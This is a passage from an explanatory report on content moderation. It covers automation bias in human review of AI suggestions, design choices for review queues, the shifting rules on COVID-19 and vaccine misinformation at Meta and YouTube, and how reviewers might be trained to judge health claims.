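Suppose that one alert in 100 prevents harm, and that checking an alert properly takes two minutes. A doctor who checks every alert spends 200 minutes for each patient she protects. That is worthwhile if the harm is a fatal reaction, but probably not if it is a mild rash, because other patients need her time too. Doctors also have information that the software lacks, such as that a patient has taken the two flagged drugs together for years without trouble.

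A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that people are ignoring warnings they should heed. In the New York clinics, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts. They may have been more careful, or they may have been less confident about disagreeing because they had less training in pharmacology. The acceptance rates don't show which group treated its patients better.

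A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital where the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant ones. That could have happened even if the pharmacists were no more attentive than before. If they override 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 of those 930, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%. Removing the 500 alerts would still be worthwhile because it saves time. To find out whether the pharmacists had become more attentive, someone would have to check whether they now heed more of the alerts that matter.

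Ignoring warnings becomes dangerous when people stop distinguishing between them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on hospital monitoring devices, describes staff who ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was deteriorating, and some who deliberately switched alarms off. Similarly, a moderator who dismisses every flag from an unreliable classifier saves a lot of time but also dismisses the few correct ones.

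### When the machine suggests the wrong answer

A reviewer who distrusts a classifier may ignore its correct flags, while one who trusts it too much may accept its mistakes. The second problem, called automation bias, was known long before today's language models. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone in tasks where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone in tasks where the AI was more accurate.

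In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wrong suggestions on a task close to moderation. They gave 450 people in Germany a simulated social media feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and asked them to report illegal posts and choose the legal provision each one broke. A third had no help. Another third saw one provision that the AI highlighted, with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. For everyone who had help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

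| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 87% | 46% |
| Arguments for and against | 82% | 74% |

Both groups saw the same wrong provision, and the list of arguments included the strongest case for it. The 28-percentage-point gap therefore came from how the AI presented its mistake. Many people who accepted the single suggestion could apparently have chosen correctly if the display had led them to consider alternatives.

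Plausible mistakes were the most harmful. People more often resisted a suggested provision that had nothing to do with the post than one that nearly fitted. This is a problem for companies that improve their software, because the remaining mistakes may be mostly near misses.

The participants were ordinary users filing reports, and they typically spent more than three minutes on each decision. Professional moderators would know the categories better but might have only 19 seconds per decision, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a bad suggestion would sway them.

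In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found less evidence that suggestions mislead people, but also little sign that people catch the machine's errors. They tested more than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, on questions about facts, long documents and deception. For some of the questions on which the model was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers with short explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's. They improved by 17 percentage points where the model was right and by five where it was wrong, though the five-point gain could be chance.

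People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which limits what combining their answers could achieve. A rule that chose between the two answers using the confidence attached to each reached 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, but the study was too small to establish so small a difference. Experts might have caught more errors than the public did, especially on the specialist questions.

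#### Who accepts wrong suggestions?

People differ a lot in how readily they accept a machine's answer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels, found that their attitude to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic factor. The sceptics caught more errors. A company could consider this attitude when choosing reviewers, but it should not simply hire people who dislike AI, since someone who rejects every suggestion also discards the correct ones.

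Laboratory experiments may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks resembling their real jobs. Moderators fall somewhere in between, because they know their rules, but those paid to get through 1,500 items a day have much the same incentives as crowd workers.

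A machine's suggestion can also reduce a human bias. In *Power Echoes* (2026), 50 people judged online conflicts between a more powerful party and a weaker one. Those who worked alone favoured the powerful party in five ways. AI suggestions reduced most of these biases, but made one worse and introduced another. Hiding every suggestion from reviewers would therefore prevent some helpful corrections as well as the harmful effects.

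### Changing what the reviewer sees

#### Hiding the score until she has answered

The most direct way to keep a reviewer from copying the machine's answer is to ask for hers first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this among other designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Designs that made people think before accepting the AI's advice reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but people rated the most effective designs worst.

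*AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) used a similar order for fact-checking. People wrote a note correcting a post, received supportive, neutral or argumentative feedback, and then revised the note. The researchers concluded that feedback can improve notes by making people engage with counterarguments. They did not compare this order with showing the AI's view first, so the result supports giving feedback after an answer but does not show whether the order matters.

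Hiding the score deprives the reviewer of information. On the first section's invented platform, 60 of the 100 posts that scored above 0.9 were violations, but only 20 of the 300 flagged posts with lower scores were. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 3 sets her bar to make as few mistakes as possible. Without the scores, she would make about 20 mistakes in the 400 posts. If she knew which group each post belonged to and adjusted her bar correctly for each group, she would make about 14. This assumes that her own impression is independent of the score, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

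The score would help her overall, but it would make her miss more of the violations that the software had underestimated. She would miss 27% of the violations among posts with lower scores, up from 15%. A company should therefore consider showing the score if it wants the fewest mistakes overall, but it has good reason to hide the score if it wants reviewers to catch the software's errors or produce independent labels for training it.

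A platform can get some of the benefit of both independent judgment and the software's score by showing the reviewer the score only after she has answered, then asking her to look again if the two disagree. If they disagree on one item in five and a second look takes as long as the first, this adds 20% to the reading time. A reviewer who receives only flagged posts still knows before she answers that the software suspected every one of them. Mixing in some unflagged posts would make receiving a post a weaker hint, but would also add to the reading.

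#### Giving reasons

Giving a reason with each suggestion does not reliably help reviewers reject the wrong ones. Sekwenz and colleagues gave a reason with every suggestion, and when the suggestion was wrong, people chose correctly only 46% of the time. A fluent reason for a wrong answer can make the answer more convincing. Xu and colleagues found that when people saw two explained answers, they tended to settle on the top one and discount the other, even when the other was correct.

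Showing people arguments on both sides worked much better in the reporting experiment. But when the AI was right, people who saw both sides took about 32 seconds longer, and slightly fewer of them chose correctly, though that difference could be chance. Taken at face value, the accuracy figures imply that showing both sides produces more correct decisions overall unless the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The arguments didn't improve the explanations people wrote for their decisions, which matters if a user appeals and wants to know the reason.

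Few moderators could spend an extra 32 seconds on every item. Sekwenz and colleagues suggest showing the arguments only for uncertain or high-risk cases, for example when the model's confidence is low. Using confidence this way depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. In the deception tasks that Xu and colleagues used, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A platform would need to check this for each kind of violation before using confidence to decide when to show the arguments.

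#### Inserting known violations

If reviewers miss violations because they rarely see any, a platform could add some to their queue. Airports already do something like this by projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, mainly to train screeners and check their performance.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether inserting known targets helps people find the real ones. Students searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a target. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with known targets, and pointed out each of those targets after the student had answered, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. A later experiment indicated that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback.

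Other researchers have found that inserting targets increases both hits and false alarms. Chen and Howe compared inserted targets with the Australian practice of having two people read every breast X-ray, using artificial images and volunteers who were not radiologists. Inserted targets made people more willing to report a target but did not clearly improve their ability to tell the images apart. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets increased detection, but it also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. More false alarms may be acceptable for threats of violence, where a second reviewer can check each one, but not for ordinary rudeness.

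Inserting more violations also gives reviewers more to read. In the chatbot company's queue, about 18 of every 1,000 chats are violations. Raising that share to 10% would require inserting 91 violating chats per 1,000, which adds 9% to the reading. Raising it to 50% would require 964 and nearly double the reading. If the inserted chats are graphic, reviewers would also see more disturbing material than they need to.

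The benefit may not extend to kinds of violation that the platform does not insert, such as new threats. When students in Becker's experiments searched for two different letters and the researchers inserted only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that this was because students looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers inserted more often.

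## Why is health misinformation hard to judge from a queue?

A platform can insert known violations into a review queue only if someone knows the right answers. Reviewers of health claims can agree on every fact in a post and still disagree about what to do with it, often because they are answering different questions.

### Four judgements about one headline

Early in 2021, the Chicago Tribune published an article whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine" and went on to say that the CDC, the main US public health agency, was investigating why. The headline got 54.9 million views on Facebook, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). A reviewer who finds the article in her queue could be asked any of four questions about it.

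The first question is whether the claim is false. It isn't, because the doctor had died and the CDC was investigating. Other claims are harder to classify because nobody has good evidence either way. The review *Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups* (Treadgold, Coulson and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of misinformation that counts a claim as false if it lacks scientific evidence. By that standard, the first correct report of a new side effect is misinformation until someone studies it.

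She could also be asked whether the headline is misleading. Many readers will conclude that the vaccine killed the doctor, but people also die by coincidence soon after a vaccination. If one in 1,000 people in some age group dies each year, about 38 of every million will die in any two weeks, vaccinated or not. Researchers can therefore learn very little from a single death. To find out whether a vaccine is killing people, they have to compare the number of deaths after vaccination with how many they would expect anyway.

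The article itself acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, so a conscientious reviewer who opened the link might clear the post because of text that most viewers never saw. More than 90% of people on social media read only the headline, according to Walsh in *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*.

Whether the headline is harmful is a separate question that depends on what people do after reading it. If it persuades them to skip a vaccine that would have protected them, it does harm. But a true warning about a dangerous vaccine would also lead people to skip it, and they would benefit. To judge harm, the reviewer needs to know how the headline affects readers and how risky the vaccine is, and she can't learn either from the post.

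Finally, the reviewer has to judge whether the headline breaks the platform's written rule. In 2022, Meta removed about 80 specific claims about COVID-19, which the Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023) describes in detail. Meta exempted jokes, political opinions, questions and some personal stories. A personal story was exempt if it identified the person it was about, made no categorical claim and did not urge anyone to act. The table applies those rules to the headline and some invented variations.

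| Post | Is it false? | Could it mislead? | Under Meta's 2022 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tribune headline | No | Yes | Stays up |
| "Did the vaccine kill this doctor?" | It makes no claim | Yes | Stays up as a question |
| "My brother Tom died two weeks after his jab" | The reviewer can't check | Yes | Stays up as a personal story |
| "The jab killed my brother Tom" | Perhaps nobody knows | Yes | Unclear |
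| "COVID vaccines kill most people who get them" | Yes | Yes | Comes down |

The five posts could have much the same effect on a nervous reader, but only the last is an easy removal. The fourth is both a grieving relative's story and a flat statement about cause, and a reviewer has 19 seconds to decide which matters more. The decision also depends on whether somebody paid to promote the post. Meta's *Vaccine Discouragement* policy bars advertisers from discouraging vaccination by questioning whether vaccines work, so a question that is acceptable in an ordinary post may not be in an advertisement.

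### What a queue of flagged posts leaves out

The Tribune headline was part of a large study of what put Americans off COVID-19 vaccines. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) reasoned that a post does widespread harm only if it persuades people and many people see it, so they estimated both.

Researchers showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility. The researchers used these results to train a model that predicted the effect of each of the 13,206 vaccine-related links that were popular on Facebook between January and March 2021. They then combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

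False claims about vaccines were more persuasive than unflagged stories that raised doubts about them, but they got far fewer views. Seeing a false claim lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points, according to CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation got only 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion in the data. The unflagged stories got hundreds of millions, and one Tribune headline got over six times as many views as all the flagged links combined. Averaged over Facebook's roughly 233 million American users, the flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points, while the unflagged stories lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

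On these figures, reviewers who removed every flagged link before anyone saw it would have prevented only about 2% of the combined effect (0.05 ÷ 2.33). Working faster or more accurately would not have prevented the rest, which came from links that were never flagged as misinformation. Lowering the classifier's threshold would not have helped much either, because a classifier that looks for false claims should give an accurate headline a low score.

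The flagging may still have been useful. Facebook was already removing some false posts and showing others to fewer people, which is probably one reason the flagged links had so few views. The 2% is the damage the links still did under that moderation, and they might have done far more without it.

The estimates also depend on several steps that could go wrong. Participants stated their intentions just after reading a headline, and a model extended the results to thousands of untested headlines. A drop of 2.28 percentage points among 233 million people would mean about 5.3 million missed vaccinations if every change of intention led to one. In an exploratory analysis, Allen and colleagues put the number at up to 3 million. Even if the true figure were much lower, the difference between flagged and unflagged links is so large that it would probably remain.

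Jennifer Allen recommends that platforms prioritize posts from the accounts with the most followers. That would bring the Tribune headline to a reviewer's attention, but the reviewer would still have to decide what to do with an accurate report from a reputable newspaper. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful, whether or not it was true. A queue sorted by predicted effect would therefore also put correct safety warnings near the top, including some that people urgently need to see.

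Instead of removing a post, Meta could label it and show it to fewer people if fact-checkers rated it as "missing context". However, the Oversight Board reports that fact-checkers prioritized provable falsehoods and clear hoaxes, and never looked at the overwhelming majority of posts in their queue. In a 90-day period in late 2022, an average of only 3% of Facebook users and 19% of Instagram users clicked to see why a post had its label.

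### When the right answer changes

On 8 February 2021, Facebook announced that it would remove claims that the coronavirus was man-made, as Cheney (2021) reported in *Facebook ramps up fight against COVID-19 vaccine misinformation*. It stopped removing them on 26 May. Meta recorded the change in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020), a page it kept updating. Nobody had shown that the virus was man-made, but scientists and governments were taking the possibility of a laboratory accident more seriously, and Facebook could no longer treat the virus's origin as settled.

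The claim was on the list of banned claims for 107 days. Removing a post that made the claim was correct on 25 May but a mistake two days later. The earlier removals stay in the records, and if the company trains a classifier on them without checking them against the new list, the classifier will keep flagging a claim that the rules now allow.

Official advice also changed on more practical matters, such as face masks. *The challenges of responding to misinformation during a pandemic* (Baker, Wade and Walsh, 2020) points out that the World Health Organization (WHO) at first advised against masks, contrary to much scientific advice, and updated its guidance on 5 June 2020. A reviewer who removed everything that contradicted the WHO would have removed posts recommending masks in April and posts opposing them in late June. Leading medical journals also published and later retracted papers on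 COVID-19 treatments, so even a reviewer who looked up the research could have relied on a bad study.

A list can also be too crude from the start. Meta asked a public health authority whether it was false that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks, and whether the claim could lead people to refuse vaccination. The authority replied that there was no evidence that they do, but noted reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, especially in teenage boys and young men. It also warned that unfounded fear about heart attacks or other heart conditions could lead people to refuse the vaccine. A reviewer who knows only that "heart attacks" is on the list may remove a father's post saying that the vaccine damaged his son's heart, even though he may be describing myocarditis.

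Someone has to keep checking health claims against the evidence. According to the Oversight Board, as of April 2023 Meta had not gone back to the health authorities to ask whether the claims on its list were still false and dangerous.

Even a list of false claims that follows official guidance can become hard to apply if the authority departs from the evidence. In November 2025, the CDC changed its website to call the statement that vaccines do not cause autism not evidence-based, although large studies have found no link. Meta and YouTube both still list the claim that vaccines cause autism as false. But YouTube defines medical misinformation as content that contradicts local health authorities, so for an American video, its general definition now conflicts with its listed example.

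Health misinformation is hard to judge mainly when it involves new diseases, new products or political disputes. The evidence against apricot kernels as a cancer cure has not changed in years, so a fixed list works well for claims like that.

### Meta's and YouTube's rules from 2020 to 2026

Before 2020, Meta removed health misinformation only when a local partner warned that a particular post could contribute to imminent physical harm. The pandemic led it to ban whole categories of claims worldwide for the first time, according to Clegg (2022) in *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*. YouTube made a similar change, and both companies later dropped most of their COVID-19 rules. The table draws on Clegg, YouTube's policy change log, and Broniatowski and colleagues (2023) for the dates of Facebook's vaccine rules.

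| Year | Meta | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Bans false claims about COVID-19 (January) and COVID-19 vaccines (December) | Bans COVID-19 claims that contradict health authorities, then adds vaccine claims (October) |
| 2021 | Adds vaccines in general and the man-made virus (February), then drops the latter (May) | Extends its rules to all approved vaccines (September) |
| 2022 | Asks the Oversight Board whether to keep removing COVID-19 claims (July) | Adds unsafe abortion methods and false claims about side effects of abortion (July) |
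| 2023 | Ends the COVID-19 rules except in countries with a declared emergency (June) | Announces the end of several COVID-19 rules and adds cancer treatments (September) |
| 2025 | Announces the end of its US fact-checking partnerships (January) | Brings COVID-19 under its general medical rules (March) and adds tobacco and nicotine (October) |

It is a little unclear when YouTube ended its separate COVID-19 rules, since Cheddar's *YouTube to start bringing back creators banned for misinformation* dates the change to 2024. In September 2025, YouTube said it would offer people banned under the old rules a way to return.

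As of November 2026, Meta's *Misinformation* policy still bans claims that vaccines are poisonous, that they cause autism or sudden infant death, and that vitamin C works as well as vaccines. Meta also removes "miracle cures" such as bleach if they are likely to cause serious injury and have no legitimate medical use. The rule for public health emergencies remains but no longer mentions COVID-19, so Meta could use it again in another pandemic.

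YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy*, as it stood in July 2026, covers vaccine safety, cancer treatments, abortion and infant formula, among other subjects. It also names apricot seeds, so the apricot-kernel video from the first section clearly breaks the rule on YouTube. Meta's examples of miracle cures do not include apricot seeds. A reviewer at Meta would have to decide whether eating the kernels is likely to cause serious injury, which requires knowing that they release cyanide.

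The two companies have also changed what people may say about whether vaccines work. YouTube's earlier *Medical misinformation policy* banned claims that vaccines do not reduce the risk of catching a disease. The current one bans claims that vaccines do nothing to prevent disease or do not make it less severe. Meta now explicitly lets people say that the COVID-19, flu and malaria vaccines do not prevent those infections, but removes the same claim about the polio vaccine. A reviewer who remembers the 2021 rules could therefore confidently make the wrong decision.

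Neither company claims its list is complete. Meta explains that it can't list all misinformation because "what is true one minute may not be true the next minute". YouTube warns that its updates can lag behind new official guidance, and it has added exceptions that take judgement to apply. For example, it may now allow misinformation in campaign speeches, parliamentary proceedings and people's descriptions of their own experience. It still removes such descriptions if the channel shows a pattern of promoting medical misinformation, which a reviewer can't see from a single video.

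### Who can judge a health claim?

If reviewers lack the knowledge to judge a claim, the platform could ask professional fact-checkers, doctors or a large group of ordinary users.

Professional fact-checkers mostly agree about clear cases. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked, and found only one direct conflict after allowing for small differences between their rating scales. But fact-checkers choose claims they think they can settle. *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (Chloe Lim, 2018) found much less agreement between PolitiFact and the Washington Post on statements in the middle of the scale, such as half-true ones. Both studies dealt largely with politics, where a fact-checker can often look up a vote or a budget. Simon Wood, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told the Oversight Board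 that fact-checkers lack the technical knowledge to check complex scientific papers.

Doctors have more of that knowledge, but they disagree too. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to build *HealthBench* (2025), which tests chatbots' answers to health questions. To check the scoring, several physicians judged whether an answer met a particular criterion, such as telling the user to get emergency care when necessary. They agreed with each other roughly 55% to 75% of the time, depending on what they were judging, when chance alone would give at least 50%. They were grading advice to one person rather than the truth of a public claim, so they might disagree more or less often about posts. Still, the results are a reason not to treat one doctor's opinion as the correct answer.

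Groups of ordinary people can judge articles surprisingly well. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Jennifer Allen, Antonio Arechar and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to rate 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles, and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average (1 would be perfect agreement). The average rating of a small, politically balanced group of laypeople matched the fact-checkers' ratings about as closely as the fact-checkers matched each other, though the laypeople read only the headline and opening sentence.

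*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reported less encouraging results. Groups of ordinary people judged popular articles soon after publication, and they did not match professional fact-checkers, even with the help of machine learning. Groups did best when they included only people with a lot of political knowledge. A queue also contains mostly new articles, so this result may be the better guide to moderation. A headline like the Tribune's would be hard for any crowd to judge, since people could correctly rate it as accurate and still miss the false impression it gives.

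Through Community Notes, which began on Twitter (now X), users can write corrections to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and X publishes it only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Matthew Allen, Nimit Desai and colleagues checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. They judged about 97% accurate, and about half cited highly credible sources.

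That result is excellent, but it is closer to measuring precision than recall. The researchers checked what the published notes said, not how many misleading posts had no note or how many people saw a post before its note appeared. The need for agreement probably keeps out many bad notes, but it may also keep out good ones on politically divisive subjects, such as vaccines in the United States, where Meta now relies on a similar system.

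#### Whom does the public trust to decide?

An accurate decision does little to settle a dispute if people reject the decision-maker. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans who should decide whether posts are harmfully misleading. Each participant rated 20 hypothetical panels from 1 to 7 on qualities such as fairness and trustworthiness. The researchers told participants to imagine disagreeing with the panel's decision, because legitimacy matters most when people disagree.

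| Who decides | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject, such as health professionals | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Three journalists | 3.7 |
| Three laypeople, politically balanced | 3.6 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin toss | 2.8 |

A lay panel matched the experts' score of 4.2 when it had 30 people from a nationally representative pool who had passed a test of news knowledge and discussed each post. Increasing the panel to 3,000 people brought no further benefit. Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, but still preferred them to a basic lay panel. Republicans rated the best lay panels above the best expert panels, while Democrats did the reverse.

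These are opinions about hypothetical panels, and a popular panel can still be wrong. The survey also left out the people who make most of these decisions, paid moderators working from a company's guidelines. A platform couldn't use the best panels for more than a few posts anyway. If 30 people each spent three minutes on every one of the 1,500 items that an Indian moderator reviews in a shift, they would need 2,250 hours, or about 281 eight-hour shifts. There are also too few fact-checkers and doctors to review this many posts, so most health claims will still go to a reviewer who is neither.

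### Dissent, patients' experience and public health

When official advice about a new disease is wrong, the first people to notice and contradict it will usually have little published evidence, because nobody has done the research yet. A reviewer cannot easily tell them from people who are mistaken. Removing their posts also removes some of the information that might have led the authorities to correct their advice, so the error may last longer. The platform is unlikely to notice its mistake, because it checks its decisions against the same official advice.

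Patients are often among these first people. Felicity Callard and Elisa Perego, in *How and why patients made Long Covid* (2021), describe how people who were still ill months after a supposedly mild infection found each other on social media in 2020. They named the condition before most doctors recognised it. Official guidance at the time suggested that mild cases lasted about two weeks, so a reviewer who enforced it strictly would have had grounds to remove these patients' posts. Treadgold and colleagues note that online patient groups have found problems that health professionals had not considered, and that some have led to campaigns for better care.

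Large queues make this objection stronger. The American Civil Liberties Union told the Oversight Board that distinguishing fact from fiction, and opinion or experience from assertion, is difficult at scale, so Meta would stifle legitimate speech. The Board also heard concerns that some governments had used the pandemic to suppress criticism of their response to it. In 2025, lawyers for Alphabet, which owns YouTube, told a congressional committee that the Biden administration had pressed the company to remove COVID-19 posts that broke no rule, according to *YouTube will let creators who spread covid misinformation back on the site* (Nguyen, 2025).

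People who defend removal can reply that waiting for a debate to settle also kills people. A good rebuttal the following week will not help someone who drinks bleach because of a video. The WHO advised Meta that the risk of irreversible physical harm is high during a declared emergency. Patients are among those at risk. Treadgold and colleagues reviewed 14 articles and found more evidence of poor information than of good in patient groups, particularly about long-term and life-threatening conditions, although members often corrected each other.

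Meta's exemptions for questions and personal stories partly meet the objection, but Baker and colleagues point out that people who spread disinformation deliberately use questions and anecdotes to create doubt. A platform must therefore either remove such posts and silence some patients, or leave them up and protect some people who are lying. More time per post would help only a little, because a sincere story and an invented one can use the same words.

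The public-health case also depends on whether removal works, and the evidence is not encouraging. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (Broniatowski and colleagues) found that Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content under its new rules, along with some pro-vaccine content, but overall engagement with anti-vaccine content did not fall. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that the share of sampled posts from vaccine-sceptical communities rose from about 25% before Twitter introduced its rules to about 60% by the end of 2022. The share might have risen even more without the rules, since the period also included vaccine mandates and a change of ownership at Twitter.

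Meta removed 27 million posts for COVID-19 misinformation between March 2020 and July 2022 and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal, just under 5%. Nobody knows how many of the removals were wrong, because Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity and many users presumably never appealed.

The case for removal is strongest for bleach and similar "cures", because the reviewer does not have to predict how the science will develop and a mistaken removal suppresses very little that anyone needs to know. The case is weakest for reports of side effects from a new drug or vaccine, where there is little evidence and patients may know something the authorities do not. For uncertain claims, Baker and colleagues recommend that the platform add a label linking to the official advice, and remove the label if the claim turns out to be right. Other patients could then still find the post, but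 someone would have to recheck the label as the evidence came in.

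## What training do reviewers need for health claims, and does it work?

Companies can't afford to train moderators to the level of a doctor, but they can give moderators a narrower task and someone to ask about posts they can't assess themselves.

### Who needs to know what

Take an invented post: "New study says my blood pressure tablets DOUBLE your risk of cancer. Mine are in the bin."

The first reviewer compares the post with a list of claims that medical staff have assessed. She has to recognise a listed claim in slang, a joke or a picture caption, and notice when a claim is not on the list. The claim in this post is not listed, but the post names a medicine and its author has stopped taking it. That is enough for her to pass the post on without knowing whether the tablets cause cancer.

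Moderators need to know which items not to pass on to a specialist. An Indian moderator reviews 1,500 items in a shift. If she passes on 30 of them and each takes a specialist 15 minutes, her referrals alone fill seven and a half hours of a specialist's day.

The specialist finds the study and works out what it measured. A result from people taking four times the usual dose may not apply at the usual dose, and a result from men over 70 may not apply to a pregnant woman. The specialist also reads the rest of the thread, because a poster urging strangers to throw away their tablets needs a different response from one who is frightened and asking for advice.

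A doctor or public-health expert gets involved when specialists disagree, or when a spreading claim is not on the list. Since doctors disagree too, the new entry should give the reasons for the decision, its date and the kind of evidence that would change it. Someone has to reopen the entry when such evidence appears, which Meta had not done with its COVID-19 list.

### What the course would cover

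#### Kinds of evidence

A specialist has to know what different studies can show. An experiment on cells in a dish can suggest a treatment but can't show that it works in people, since even bleach kills cancer cells in a dish. A report on one patient can't separate a treatment's effect from coincidence. An observational study compares people who took something with people who did not, but the two groups may differ in other ways. People who take vitamins, for example, also smoke less. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should be alike in everything else. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question using a method set in advance, and it is only as reliable as those studies.

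Teaching reviewers a simple ranking of evidence would be a mistake, because even large trials can miss rare side effects. A trial that gives a drug to 15,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including a case of a side effect that affects one person in 50,000. A specialist who dismissed all evidence ranked below a randomised trial would also dismiss early warnings from doctors and patients.

Teachers have already turned much of this into lessons for people without medical training. The Informed Health Choices project teaches nine ideas for judging claims about treatments, including that dramatic effects are rare, that personal stories are a poor basis for most claims, and that old and widely used treatments are not necessarily safe. *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* (Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the project in Kenya.

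*Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast* (Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues, 2020) tested a podcast from the same project on Ugandan parents. The podcast teaches that the opinion of an expert or authority alone is not enough to establish what a treatment does. That is good advice, but it would cause trouble in a moderation course because YouTube's rules defer to local health authorities. A well-taught reviewer will sometimes think a rule is wrong about the medicine. The course should tell her to apply the rule anyway and give her a way to report the problem to whoever maintains the list.

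#### Absolute and relative risk

The claim about blood pressure tablets could be accurate and still badly misleading. Here are invented results from a study that followed two groups of 10,000 people for five years:

| | Without tablets | With tablets | Relative change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who got the cancer | 2 | 4 | 100% more | 2 more |
| People who had a stroke | 300 | 225 | 25% fewer | 75 fewer |

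The tablets doubled the number of cancers from two to four, which is one extra case for every 5,000 people who took them. They also cut strokes by 25%, which prevented strokes in 75 people. Someone who reads only the relative figures could easily conclude that the tablets do more harm than good.

The doubling may be due to chance, because it rests on six cases. If the tablets had no effect on cancer, at least four of the six would still fall in the tablet group about a third of the time. A specialist can catch many posts of this type by asking how many people were affected, which takes no statistics beyond division.

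#### Looking outside the post

A professional-looking website with doctors in white coats may belong to a company that sells supplements, and reading its pages closely may not reveal that. Professional fact-checkers leave the site and search for what others have written about it, a habit educators call lateral reading. For the post about tablets, a specialist would look up the study itself, who paid for it, and how other researchers responded. This takes minutes, so teaching it to a moderator who has 19 seconds per item is pointless unless her employer also gives her more time.

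#### Remedies, jokes and personal stories

Companies have to hire reviewers who already know local remedies, because this knowledge is hard to teach to someone from another continent. A Hindi-speaking reviewer, for example, will know that *karela* is bitter melon, which many families eat for dinner. A post may only be suggesting it as food, but one that suggests it in place of insulin could kill someone with type 1 diabetes. Translation software would probably translate the word correctly, but it is less likely to convey how people talk about the remedy and whether they normally take it alongside medicine or instead of it.

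To judge jokes and personal testimony, reviewers need practice on real examples from the place whose posts they review. They have to tell a parody of a miracle cure from an advertisement for one, and a patient's account of her own illness from a sales pitch that opens with a story about a sick relative. If the platform exempts personal stories, as Meta's COVID-19 rules did, they also need to know exactly when the exemption stops applying.

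#### Signs of an emergency

People who make health claims are often ill or desperate, and a reviewer checking whether a claim is true can miss that its author is in danger. Robinson, Thorn and colleagues (2023), in *The steps that young people and suicide prevention professionals think*, surveyed 23 professionals and 43 young people, most of whom had their own experience of self-harm or suicide. All the young people wanted moderators trained to handle disclosures, judge risk and respond to unsafe posts. Among the professionals, 95% supported training in responding to unsafe posts, but only 77% in judging risk.

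The survey also suggests which distinctions a course should teach. More than 80% of each group wanted companies to report a livestream of self-harm or suicide to the emergency services or police, but only 18% of the professionals and 37% of the young people wanted companies to tell the police about every user at risk of suicide. Most people in both groups would put a warning or age limit on pictures of healed injuries, and far more would remove pictures of fresh injuries than of healed ones. These are the opinions of a small sample, and they do not show that training improves decisions.

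### What companies disclose

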